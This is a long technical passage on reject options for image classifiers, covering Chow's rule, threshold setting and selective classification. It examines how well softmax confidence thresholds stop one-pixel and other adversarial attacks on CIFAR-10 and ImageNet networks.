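The standard rule comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and a rejection costs c, which lies between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability of the most probable class for a given image. Answering with that class is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Any other answer would be wrong at least as often. Rejecting always costs c, so answering is no more expensive than rejecting when

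1 − p ≤ c, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − c.

The decision on one image doesn't affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower loss for each image also minimizes the total loss.

With c = 0.1, the classifier should answer only when p is at least 0.9. The table applies this to three pictures, including the cat from the earlier softmax example:

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Frog | Expected cost of answering | Decision |
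|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear frog | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Answer "frog" |
| Cat | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 | Reject |
| Blurred animal | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 | Reject |

The expected loss is 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.23, compared with 0.73 for answering all three and 0.30 for rejecting all three. If the loss for a rejection were 0.3 instead, the threshold would fall to 0.7 and the classifier would answer "cat" for the second picture.

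Rejection is pointless if its penalty, c, is too high. With K classes, the most probable class has a probability of at least 1/K, so the expected penalty for answering is at most 1 − 1/K, or 0.9 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Hendrickx and colleagues give the upper limit for c as 1/K, which is correct only for two classes.

Chow also showed that the error rate follows from how the number of rejections changes with the threshold. Suppose raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 rejects another 100 images. Their top classes have probabilities between 0.90 and 0.91, so nine or ten of the answers would have been wrong. Rejecting another 100 images between 0.98 and 0.99 would prevent only one or two errors. If the probabilities are right, adding up these expected errors over all thresholds gives the error rate without the need to label the images.

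### How the assumptions fail without an attacker

Chow's rule is optimal if the classifier's probabilities are correct and the images come from the distribution for which they are correct. Neither condition is guaranteed, even when nobody is trying to fool the classifier.

The simplest failure is overconfidence. Suppose a network assigns a confidence of 0.95 to each of 1,000 images but classifies only 800 correctly. If each error adds a loss of 1 and each rejection adds c = 0.1, the rule answers all of them for a total loss of 200, whereas rejecting them all would have given a loss of 100. If the network is equally overconfident about every class, its owner can fix this by raising the threshold.

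A higher threshold doesn't help if the network's confidence is off by different amounts for different classes. Say the network is right about 98% of the images it labels "cat" with a confidence of 0.92, but only 70% of those it labels "truck" with a confidence of 0.95. Any single threshold that rejects these trucks also rejects the cats. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

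Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, makes the related point that calibration, which adjusts a network's confidence to match its accuracy, can't fix ranking errors alone. In the example, any adjustment that keeps the confidences in the same order still leaves the trucks above the cats.

A change in the mix of images can also make correct probabilities wrong. Suppose a network learned from equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and a certain blurry shape appeared nine times as often in the cat pictures. A picture with that shape then had a 0.9 probability of showing a cat. An animal shelter now uses the network on a set of pictures where dog pictures outnumber cat pictures nine to one. The two ratios cancel out, so a picture with the shape shows a cat only half the time. The network still reports 0.9 and answers "cat", but its probability of error is 0.5 instead of 0.1.

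Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018) point out in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* that the costs may not be constant either. In a cancer test, missing a dividing cell may cost ten times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1 and a rejection 0.1, the classifier should answer "mitosis" when the probability of mitosis is at least 0.9, but "normal" only when it is at most 0.01.

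Rejection can still be useful when confidence isn't a true probability. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) gives the exact condition under which raising the threshold never lowers the accuracy of the remaining answers. The answers in any confidence band must be no more accurate on average than all the answers above that band. Suppose 100 answers with confidences between 0.8 and 0.9 are 95% accurate, while 100 answers above 0.9 are only 85% accurate. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 then lowers the accuracy from 90% to 85%.

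Doku tested this condition on recommendation and other ranking systems rather than image classifiers. On film ratings split by date, a confidence signal that counted past observations broke the condition three times, as often as abstaining at random did. The signal was high where old observations were plentiful, even though people's tastes had changed. Signals that used disagreement between models or the age of the data broke the condition only once or twice.

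### How well it works on ordinary errors

A reject option for a neural network usually thresholds the softmax confidence, which *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes as the standard baseline for predicting when a classifier will fail. This method needs no retraining and no access to the network's weights.

With a confidence threshold, the classifier can answer correctly, answer wrongly, reject an image it would have got wrong, or reject one it would have got right. To compare thresholds, researchers plot the error rate among the answered images against coverage, the share of images the classifier answers. If wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than correct ones, the error rate falls quickly as coverage drops from 100%.

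In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a classifier got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. Rejecting the 1,000 images with the lowest softmax confidence removed 425 of these errors, or 60%. Rejecting 1,000 at random would remove about 71. The classifier had labeled the other 575 rejected images correctly, so the reject option discarded more right answers than wrong ones.

The paper also ranks the images by entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. At 90% coverage, this works about as well as softmax confidence:

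| Images answered | Errors remaining | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 708 | 7.1% |
| 9,000 | 281 | 3.1% |
| 8,000 | 98 | 1.2% |
| 7,000 | 43 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 8 | 0.2% |

Rejection therefore works well on these ordinary errors, but removing nearly all of them means rejecting a large share of the images. A few errors have high enough confidence scores to remain even when the classifier rejects half of the images.

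A perfect ranking would put every error below every correct answer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses this ideal to measure how far a real classifier falls short. If a classifier labels a share a of all images correctly, the ideal ranking gives no errors at coverages up to a, and an accuracy of a/C at any higher coverage C. In the ShiftGuard example, a is 92.92%, so the ideal ranking gives no errors at 90% coverage, while the entropy ranking's accuracy is 3.1 percentage points lower.

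Even a very good ranking may not reach the ideal, because the ideal assumes that every error is avoidable. If a blurred picture is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, no confidence score can show which answer will be wrong. Rabanser separates the shortfall into five sources, including this kind of noise, networks that can't represent the right answer, and poor ranking.

The area under the error-coverage curve is a common summary, but *A Canary in the Neural Mine* warns that it mixes the quality of the ranking with the classifier's overall accuracy. Consider a network that makes errors on 2% of images and rejects at random. Its error rate is 2% at every coverage, so the area is 0.020. A network that makes errors on 20% of images but ranks them perfectly has an area of

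0.2 + 0.8 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.021.

The first network scores slightly better, although its reject option is worthless.

### Where to set the threshold

Chow's rule gives the threshold from the penalty for a rejection, but only if the network's probabilities are right. Otherwise, the owner can set the threshold by checking the network's confidence on clean images with known labels.

One way to set the threshold is to limit the share of correct answers that the classifier rejects, for instance to 1%. Suppose the owner sets aside 5,000 clean images and the network gets 4,600 of them right. The owner sorts those 4,600 by confidence and sets the threshold at the 47th lowest value, so that at most 46 of them, or 1%, fall below it. With a sample of this size, the classifier would probably reject between 0.7% and 1.3% of its correct answers on new images from the same source.

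Hendrickx and colleagues mention a similar method that uses the first or second percentile of the correctly classified training images. Images kept out of training are a safer choice because networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on.

This method limits unnecessary rejections but doesn't set how many errors the classifier must catch. In the ShiftGuard example, the 575 correct answers rejected at 90% coverage were 6.2% of all correct answers. A 1% limit would allow only 92 such rejections, so the threshold would have to be lower, and the classifier would catch fewer than 425 of the errors.

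Some thresholds are never worth using. Suppose a model classifies seven images, and its answers, in order of increasing confidence, are wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, right and right. Rejecting the first two removes two errors and no right answers. Rejecting the first four removes three errors and one right answer. Rejecting the first three is worse than rejecting two, because it loses a right answer without removing another error. Fischer and colleagues use this to find every useful threshold by sorting the images once and going through the list.

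Another way to set the threshold is to require a certain accuracy and answer as many images as possible. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) selects thresholds this way. If the answers must be 98% accurate and the best threshold gives 85% coverage, the classifier answers 0.98 × 0.85 = 83.3% of all images correctly. The paper picks these thresholds using the test images, which is reasonable for comparing methods, but in actual use the threshold has to be fixed before anyone knows the right labels.

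*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) compares three ways to set the threshold in advance, using 1,000 labelled images and a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. The most cautious method, Learn then Test, is designed to meet the accuracy target with high probability. Conformal risk control is designed to meet it only on average, so the classifier can answer on more images. The third method is between these two in caution. The guarantees apply to new images from the same source as the labelled ones.

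A strict guarantee can make a classifier reject more images than necessary. For a target of at most 5% errors, *ShiftGuard* used 1,000 calibration images to set an entropy threshold. The classifier answered 84.82% of the test images, with an error rate of 2.05%. With a threshold set for a 10% target, it answered 93.97% with an error rate of 4.45%, which also met the 5% target on these images. The thresholds were so strict because the method's error limits had to hold for 315 possible rules at once, with 95% confidence.

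### Ambiguity and novelty

A classifier may reject an image for either of two reasons. In ambiguity rejection, more than one class is plausible, as with a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. In novelty rejection, the image resembles nothing in the training data, as with an X-ray given to an animal classifier.

Hendrickx and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the expected squared error for an input into three parts:

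expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Ambiguity can come from noise, the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect model, or from bias, the systematic error of a model that can't represent the right relationship. Variance measures how much the prediction would change if the model were trained on a different sample of data. It is high for novel inputs because the training data provides little information about what the model should predict there. The survey treats ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection as mutually exclusive, but the formula allows noise and variance to both be high for the same input.

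One of the survey's examples is a model that identifies stages of sleep. It was trained only on adults, and was 77.7% accurate on adults but 66.8% on children. Without using the model's confidence, a separate outlier detector rejected most of the children's recordings because they looked different from the adults'.

Softmax confidence mainly measures ambiguity. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a classifier that knows only cats and dogs must divide all the probability between them, even for a picture of a truck. Confidence can also rise as an input moves away from the training data. For example, if a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term gives the cat a logit 1.5 above the dog's, its confidence is 0.82. Doubling every input value doubles the difference to 3 and raises the confidence to 0.95, even if no training image had such large values.

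### Separate measures in prototype classifiers

The distinction is easier to see in prototype classifiers, which store one or more typical points, called prototypes, for each class and give a new input the label of the nearest prototype. Learning vector quantisation is a family of methods for placing the prototypes.

Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2014), in *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization*, compare several measures of certainty for these classifiers. Let d⁺ be the squared distance to the nearest prototype, w⁺, and d⁻ the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, w⁻. Three of the measures are:

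- Distance to the decision boundary, |d⁺ − d⁻| / (2‖w⁺ − w⁻‖). A low value indicates ambiguity.
- Distance to the nearest prototype. A high value indicates novelty.
- Relative similarity, (d⁻ − d⁺) / (d⁻ + d⁺). A value near 0 can indicate either.

As an example, put a cat prototype at (0, 0) and a dog prototype at (10, 0). The boundary is the vertical line halfway between them. All four inputs in the table are nearest to the cat prototype:

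| Input | Distance to boundary | Distance to nearest prototype | Relative similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a typical cat | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| (4.8, 0), between cat and dog | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.08 |
| (1, 30), far from both | 4.0 | 30.0 | 0.04 |
| (−20, 0), far away on the cat side | 25.0 | 20.0 | 0.38 |

Rejecting inputs less than 1 from the boundary catches only the ambiguous input between cat and dog. Rejecting inputs more than 10 from the nearest prototype catches only the two distant ones. A relative similarity threshold of 0.1 catches the ambiguous input and one distant input, but misses the one at (−20, 0), which is much closer to the cat prototype than to the dog prototype. Using both distance thresholds together catches all three.

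Fischer and colleagues tested these measures on one artificial dataset and four real ones, including small patches of outdoor photographs and pictures of rotated objects. Using both distance thresholds gave the best results in nearly every case, but finding the best pair required an exhaustive search. Relative similarity usually performed almost as well with a single threshold. On the artificial data, where the true probabilities were known, it did nearly as well as Chow's rule.

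The distance to the nearest prototype did poorly on every dataset when used alone. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the data contained fewer outliers than ambiguous points. *ShiftGuard* found a similar weakness in a neural network. When the classifier answered only the 5,000 images that a score ranked as most reliable, it made 48 errors using a score based only on distances between internal features, compared with 8 using entropy. Most errors on ordinary test images therefore seem to come from ambiguity, which is what a confidence threshold detects best.

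### Which kind would a changed pixel trigger?

Hendrickx and colleagues list an attacker who deliberately misleads the model as a source of novelty. An image with one altered pixel is novel in the sense that a bright dot in an unexpected place may be very rare in the training data, but the image can still be close to the training images.

On the 0–1 scale, changing one pixel moves an image by an L2 distance of at most 1.73. Two unrelated 32 by 32 images are usually much further apart. If their values typically differ by 0.25, they are 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9, apart. Suppose a clean image is 12 away from its nearest prototype. After one pixel changes, the distance is between 10.3 and 13.7, which may well be within the normal range for clean images. A novelty test that compares whole images pixel by pixel would therefore probably miss the change.

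Measuring distance between a network's internal features could give a different result. Vargas and Su's propagation maps show that the effect of one pixel can spread widely through a network, so the altered image might look unusual by this measure. But it might also look like an ordinary member of the wrong class, since its features led the network to choose that class. The size of the internal change isn't enough to tell which happens.

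A one-pixel adversarial example triggers ambiguity rejection only if it is close enough to the decision boundary for the classifier's confidence to fall below the threshold. That depends partly on how far past the boundary the attacker continues the search.

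## Why does a confidence threshold miss many one-pixel attacks?

A confidence threshold misses a one-pixel attack whenever the changed pixel raises a wrong class's probability above the threshold. Published averages imply that this happens often on noisy images, but that a strict threshold would stop many attacks on clean images. Those averages come from attackers who weren't trying to get past a threshold.

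### How confident the errors are

Su and colleagues report how confident each network was, on average, in the wrong labels it gave after successful attacks:

| Test images and goal | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, one chosen wrong label | 79.40% | 75.02% | 65.25% |
| Original, one chosen wrong label | 54.10% | 54.20% | 49.34% |
| Original, any wrong label | 56.57% | 60.08% | 53.58% |

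On ImageNet photographs, AlexNet's errors had an average confidence of only 22.91%.

On the original CIFAR-10 images, the average confidence of one-pixel errors was between 49% and 60%, which doesn't support Morshed and colleagues' claim that changing one pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification". Attacks that change more of the image produce more confident errors. In Su and colleagues' comparison, the one-pixel attack's errors averaged 60% confidence on Network in Network and 54% on a VGG network. Errors from Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's local search averaged 72% and 77%, and those from Goodfellow and colleagues' method, which changes every pixel, averaged 93% and 90%. A threshold should therefore catch more of the one-pixel attack's errors than of the other two attacks' errors.

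Allowing a few more pixels barely changed the confidence on the Kaggle images. It was 79.17% with three pixels on AllConv and 77.09% with five on Network in Network. The extra pixels let the attack succeed on images where changing one pixel had failed, and narrow successes on those images probably kept the average confidence from rising much.

Some attacks also produce much higher confidence than the average. AllConv was about 100% confident in its wrong label for each of the nine altered versions of Su and colleagues' dog picture, so no practical threshold would have rejected any of them.

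### From an average to a share

The average confidence of a set of errors limits how many can pass a given threshold, but it doesn't show how many do. Suppose ten errors have an average confidence of 0.57. A threshold of 0.6 stops all of them if each has a confidence of 0.57, but lets half through if five have 0.99 and five have 0.15.

Let m be the average, t the threshold and p the share of errors with a confidence of at least t. The average is as high as it can be when the passing errors all have a confidence of 1 and the others lie just below t. So m is at most p + (1 − p)t, which rearranges to

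p ≥ (m − t) / (1 − t).

The average is as low as it can be when the passing errors lie exactly at t and the others have the lowest confidence a top class can have, 1/K with K classes. So m is at least pt + (1 − p)/K, and

p ≤ (m − 1/K) / (t − 1/K).

For AllConv on the Kaggle images, m is 0.794. With a threshold of 0.5, the first formula gives 0.294/0.5, so at least 58.8% of the errors pass. The table applies both formulas to the three CIFAR-10 networks, using the attack that accepts any wrong label for the original images:

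| Network and test images | Errors that pass 0.5 | Errors that pass 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv, Kaggle | At least 58.8% | At most 86.8% |
| Network in Network, Kaggle | At least 50.0% | At most 81.3% |
| VGG16, Kaggle | At least 30.5% | At most 69.1% |
| AllConv, original | At least 13.1% | At most 58.2% |
| Network in Network, original | At least 20.2% | At most 62.6% |
| VGG16, original | At least 7.2% | At most 54.5% |

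A confidence threshold of 0.5 misses at least half of the errors on two of the networks when the images are noisy. On the original images, a threshold of 0.9 stops at least 37% of the errors on every network, and possibly nearly all of them.

For AlexNet, with 1,000 classes, at most 46% of the errors pass a threshold of 0.5, and at most 25% pass 0.9. These limits are calculated from the average confidence of 22.91% in the paper's results table. If the 5.53% in the paper's discussion is the right figure, at most 11% pass 0.5.

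The shares in the table count altered images rather than originals. On the Kaggle images, one original can contribute up to nine altered versions, one for each wrong label. An attacker who accepts any wrong label can send the version with the highest confidence, so the chance of getting at least one version of a vulnerable original past the threshold may differ from the share listed.

The attack fooled AllConv on 22.60% of the original images that the network had classified correctly. If at most 58.2% of those errors pass a threshold of 0.9, then at most 13.2% of the correctly classified images become accepted errors. The same calculation gives upper limits of 22.0% for Network in Network and 17.1% for VGG16.

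### What a threshold of 0.9 costs

Su and colleagues don't report the networks' confidence on unaltered images, so we can't calculate from their paper how many correct answers a threshold of 0.9 would reject. Results from another CIFAR-10 network give a rough guide. In *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018) sampled 1,000 test images that the network under test had classified correctly. With an ordinarily trained ResNet, a threshold of 0.9 rejected 2.8% of these images, and a threshold of 0.99 rejected 7.4%.

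If AllConv behaved like that ResNet, a threshold of 0.9 would stop at least 42% of the one-pixel errors on clean images while rejecting about 3% of the correct answers. That loss would be acceptable where attacks are common. Where only one image in 1,000 is a successful attack, the threshold would reject about 28 correct answers for each successful attack, including attacks it misses. A network less accurate than the ResNet would probably lose more correct answers.

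### What softmax compares

The threshold acts on a softmax probability, which depends only on the differences between logits. If one class's logit is L above each of the other K − 1, its confidence is

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−L)).

With ten classes, a confidence of 0.9 requires e^L = 81, so L is 4.4. The lead that a class needs grows with the number of rivals:

| Confidence | One serious rival | Nine equal rivals | 999 equal rivals |
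|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 11.5 |

None of these numbers measures whether the picture looks normal. If we subtract 10 from each of the cat picture's logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5, we get −6.0, −7.5 and −9.5. Logits that low might mean that the network detected hardly any sign of a cat, a dog or a frog, but the confidence is still 0.80. If a strange pixel lowers every logit by the same amount, the confidence stays the same, so the threshold can't detect the change.

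The threshold does make the attacker's task harder by a definite amount. Consider a picture where only one wrong class is a serious rival. To change the label, the attacker has to push the margin below zero. To do so with a confidence of t, the attacker has to push it down to

−ln(t / (1 − t)),

which is −2.2 for a threshold of 0.9. In the cat example, the changed pixel left a margin of −0.6 and a confidence of 0.62. A pixel that moved the logits to 1.9, 4.5 and 0.6 would leave a margin of −2.6, and the network would answer "dog" with a confidence of 0.91.

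The threshold also rejects the pictures that are easiest to attack. A picture with one serious rival class and a margin below 2.2 has a confidence below 0.9 before anyone attacks it, so the classifier already rejects it. To turn an accepted right answer into an accepted wrong one, a single pixel must therefore move the margin from at least 2.2 to at most −2.2, a change of at least 4.4. (This matches the number in the table only because ten classes and a threshold of 0.9 both give a factor of nine.) Without a reject option, the attacker could succeed on a picture with a tiny margin by changing that margin only slightly.

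Changing one pixel can sometimes shift the margin enough to produce a wrong label that the threshold accepts. In Vargas and Su's failed attack on a picture of a horse, the margin fell by about 4.5 if only one other class was a serious rival. The same drop would take a picture with a margin of 2.25 just past −2.2, so the wrong label would be accepted. Pictures with margins between about 2.3 and 4.5 would also get a wrong label, but the threshold would reject it. Larger drops would let the attack succeed on a wider range of pictures.

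### Why a threshold set on clean images gives false comfort

An owner who sets the threshold on clean images learns how often confident answers are wrong on randomly drawn images. An attacker chooses images deliberately, which breaks the assumption behind Chow's rule that the reported probabilities are correct for the images the classifier receives.

Suppose that, for one picture, one in 1,000 of the possible one-pixel changes produces a wrong label with a confidence above 0.9. If a faulty camera damages one pixel at random, the threshold fails only 0.1% of the time. An owner who tested the classifier on thousands of randomly damaged versions would conclude that the threshold works well. An attacker needs only one change that gets past the threshold, and would find about eight by trying all 8,192 combinations of position and extreme colour, if extreme colours succeed as often as other colours.

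Adding damaged pictures to the images used to set the threshold therefore doesn't solve the problem. It would correct the threshold for accidental damage, but the attacker looks for a change that random damage almost never produces.

The random attack on the Kaggle images shows how much selecting the most confident error can matter. On AllConv, the most confident random error for each image averaged 87.73% confidence, so at least 75% of these errors would pass a threshold of 0.5. For differential evolution, at least 58.8% would pass. Part of the difference may be because the random attack's errors came from easier images.

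### What the attacker searches for

Su and colleagues' searches stop early, so a search may end with a pixel at 50% confidence that could have reached 95% with a slightly different colour. The resulting confidence depends more on when the search stopped than on how much the pixel could have changed the network's output.

The ImageNet attack is even less suited to getting past a threshold, because it only lowers the true class's probability. For example, in a ten-class task, one change to a picture might leave the true class with 5% and spread the rest evenly, so that every wrong class has about 10.6%. Another might leave the true class with 9% and give a single wrong class 91%. A search that minimises the true class's probability would keep the first change and discard the second, but a threshold of 0.9 would reject the first and accept the second.

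Su and colleagues give the same explanation for AlexNet's low confidence and say that other fitness functions should produce different results. The 22.91% average comes from an attack that was not designed to concentrate the probability on one wrong label, so it is weak evidence that a threshold protects large photographs.

An adaptive attacker, one who designs the attack with the reject option in mind, needs to change only two things:

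- The search maximises the largest probability that the network gives to any wrong class.
- The search stops only when that probability passes the threshold, or when the queries run out.

Differential evolution works as before, and each candidate still takes one query. The search may need more queries per image, since it no longer stops at the first wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the sweep of extreme colours takes the same 8,192 queries if the attacker runs it to the end and keeps the most confident error.

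The attacker doesn't need to know where the threshold is. If a service returns a label for accepted images and a refusal for rejected ones, a wrong label means the altered image passed the threshold. The attacker can therefore run the sweep without seeing any probabilities.

Su and colleagues' 2017 preprint used a stopping threshold of 99%, and its results give some idea of what a more ambitious search can do. Its average confidence of 97.47% implies that at least 74% of the errors pass a threshold of 0.9, but the revised paper no longer supports that average.

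A limit of one pixel still restricts an adaptive attacker. On some pictures, changing one pixel can flip the label, but no choice of position and colour can raise the confidence of any wrong class above 0.9. The threshold protects those pictures however long the attacker searches. We can't tell from Su and colleagues' figures how many such pictures there are.

### High confidence far from the training data

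Another weakness is that common networks can assign almost full confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this for networks built from ReLU units in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

The proof uses the fact that such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and applies a different linear formula in each. As we multiply all the values of an input x by a growing number α, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on each logit is a linear function of α. For example, the cat's logit might be 2α + 1 and the dog's 1.5α + 4. The dog leads by 2.5 at α = 1, but the logits are equal at α = 6, and at α = 20 the cat leads by 7, with a confidence of 0.999.

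The theorem states that for almost any x and any ε above 0, there is an α and a class k for which

confidence in k at αx ≥ 1 − ε.

The only condition is that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which an ordinarily trained network hardly ever violates. Hein and colleagues point out that a reject option can't detect these inputs, because the network's confidence on them can be made arbitrarily high. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't help either, because the top logit's lead over the others keeps growing with α.

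This result is only indirectly relevant to one-pixel attacks. Pixel values are bounded, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. A one-pixel attack also leaves the image close to the original by most measures. Although the theorem shows that training doesn't force confidence down on unfamiliar inputs, it doesn't show that changing one pixel produces such an input.

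Their experiments with real pixel ranges are more relevant. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and set a threshold that accepted 95% of the clean test images. The table shows the network's average confidence on several kinds of image and how many of them the threshold accepted:

| Images | Average confidence | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 95% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.800 | 78.3% |
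| Smoothed random noise | 0.825 | 81.8% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 100% |
| Adversarial examples | 1.000 | 100% |

An attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) created the adversarial examples by changing every pixel by up to 0.1 on the 0–1 scale over 80 gradient steps. The network was more confident about a randomly chosen adversarial example, which it misclassified, than about a randomly chosen clean image about 97% of the time. Raising the threshold would therefore reject clean images before it rejected the attacks.

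The one-pixel errors on the original CIFAR-10 images were quite different, with average confidence of 54% to 60% when any wrong label counted. Part of the gap must come from the number of pixels, since a PGD attacker can change all 3,072 input values at once. PGD also ran for its full number of steps, while the one-pixel search stopped early. Nobody can separate these two effects from these experiments alone.

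Hein and colleagues also trained a network to give low confidence on noise, without using adversarial examples in training. Its average confidence on adversarial examples fell to 0.633, and the share that passed the threshold fell to 59%.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Wu and colleagues found that a confidence threshold did nothing to protect an ordinarily trained network. A year earlier, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth found in *SafetyNet* (2017) that a similar rule caught around half of some attacks. Both teams used CIFAR-10 and ResNets, so the difference in results probably comes mainly from the attacker's goal.

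Wu and colleagues designed their attack to defeat the threshold. For each of 1,000 correctly classified images, they ran PGD towards every wrong label, with ten random starts and 100 steps, to maximize that label's probability, and kept the most confident error. No pixel could change by more than 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. The attack fooled the ordinary network on 99.3% of the images. The network still accepted an error on 99.1% of the images with a threshold of 0.9, and on 98.9% with a threshold of 0.99.

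The result was different for a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, with changes of up to about 0.03 per pixel. The table gives the share of images with an accepted error, for attacks of increasing strength:

| Largest change per pixel | No threshold | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
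| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 9% | 3.8% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% |

The threshold removed most of the errors when the changes were very faint, but it became much less effective as the changes approached the limit used in training. A threshold of 0.9 also rejected between 10% and 13% of the correct answers on clean images, compared with 2.8% on the ordinary network.

Wu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this kind of training helps. The usual training loss is −ln q, where q is the probability of the true class. Adversarial training tries to keep this loss low even for the worst change the attacker can make. If a wrong class has a probability of at least p, the true class has at most 1 − p, so the loss is at least −ln(1 − p). Let ε be the average worst-case loss over all images. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its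 average, the share of images with a wrong answer at confidence p or higher is at most

ε / (−ln(1 − p)).

If ε is 0.5, the limit is 72% for p = 0.5, 22% for p = 0.9 and 11% for p = 0.99. Training that is only moderately successful can therefore leave many low-confidence errors while keeping high-confidence ones fairly rare, which is when a threshold is useful.

The limit applies only to the kinds of change included in the worst case. Madry and colleagues trained their network on faint changes to every pixel, but a one-pixel attack usually changes its pixel by more than ten times as much. The formula also holds for one-pixel changes, but it then requires the average worst-case loss over those changes, which Wu and colleagues didn't measure.

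Lu and colleagues instead divided the second-highest probability by the highest and, on CIFAR-10, rejected the image if the result was above 0.25. An accepted class must therefore be at least four times as probable as its nearest rival, which is a lead of about 1.4 in logits. This rule can accept answers that a confidence threshold rejects. If a network gives its top class 23% and no other class more than 5%, the ratio is at most 0.22 and the rule accepts the answer, while a confidence threshold of 0.5 rejects it. Images with the scattered probabilities that Su and colleagues describe on ImageNet could therefore pass the ratio rule more easily than a confidence threshold.

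SafetyNet combines this rule with a detector that looks for unusual patterns of activity in the network's later layers. Lu and colleagues' attacks had to fool both the classifier and a detector. They tried two detectors, SafetyNet's own, which rounds the activity to a few levels and compares it with stored examples, and an earlier one made from a small neural network, which is easier to fool with gradients. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, where L0 is the attack that tries to change few pixels and DeepFool moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary until the label changes:

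| Attack and detector | Average confidence | Rejected by the ratio rule |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 95.45% | 7.22% |
| L0, SafetyNet's detector | 73.95% | 43.58% |
| L0, small-network detector | 95.71% | 3.98% |
| DeepFool, SafetyNet's detector | 73.71% | 63.22% |
| DeepFool, small-network detector | 73.72% | 63.22% |

DeepFool's errors had the same low confidence whichever detector the attacker faced, as expected from an attack that stops at the boundary. For the L0 attack, the rule caught 44% of the altered images when the attacker had to get past SafetyNet's detector, but only 4% when the detector was easier to fool. That 4% was lower than the share of clean images the rule rejected.

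Lu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Pushing a wrong class to high confidence tends to produce unusual activity inside the network, which a good detector picks up. If the attacker avoids unusual activity, the error is less confident and the ratio rule catches it. With SafetyNet's detector, adding the rule halved the share of L0 attacks that got through, from 19.73% to 9.86%. With the weaker detector, the share fell only from 20.73% to 19.69%.

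On ImageNet, the rule did little against the L0 attack even with SafetyNet's detector. With a looser ratio limit of 0.5, it rejected 14.26% of the attacked images and 10.98% of the clean ones.

These results are consistent once the attacks are sorted by objective. Wu and colleagues' attacker aimed for high confidence and had no other constraint, so a threshold on an ordinary network was useless. DeepFool was designed only to change the label, so its errors stayed near the boundary and a threshold caught most of them. The published one-pixel attack is closer to DeepFool, because it stops early and can change so little of the image. Wu and colleagues' result suggests that an adaptive one-pixel attack would get more errors past the threshold, but their attacker could change every pixel, so their 99% is a poor guide to how many more.

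### The closest test on changed pixels

The closest published test of a confidence threshold against one-pixel attacks is in *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021). The threshold caught 93% of successful few-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, which at first seems to contradict the idea that thresholds miss many of them.

They applied the threshold to the confidence of an added classifier rather than to the attacked network's own confidence. They trained a small classifier on the outputs of each of the network's last three layers, then trained a fourth on the outputs of those three. They rejected an image when the fourth classifier's confidence fell below a threshold, which they set to reject about 10% of clean images, compared with 2.8% in Wu and colleagues' test.

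Aldahdooh and colleagues used a published library's Pixel Attack, which can change "one or more pixels". They set its limit to values of 8 and 30 on CIFAR-10, which probably means that many pixels. The drop in the network's accuracy, from 89% to 11%, also suggests that the attack changed more than one pixel. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack fooled their networks on at most about a third of the images that the networks had classified correctly.

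The attacker in this test didn't know about the extra classifiers or try to fool them. A wrong label that the attacked network gave with high confidence could get low confidence from a second classifier. When Aldahdooh and colleagues used an attack designed to produce highly confident errors, the same threshold caught only 34% of the successful cases, down from 93%. That attack can change every pixel slightly, so confidence alone doesn't explain the drop, but the drop is in the direction we would expect from the attacks' different objectives.

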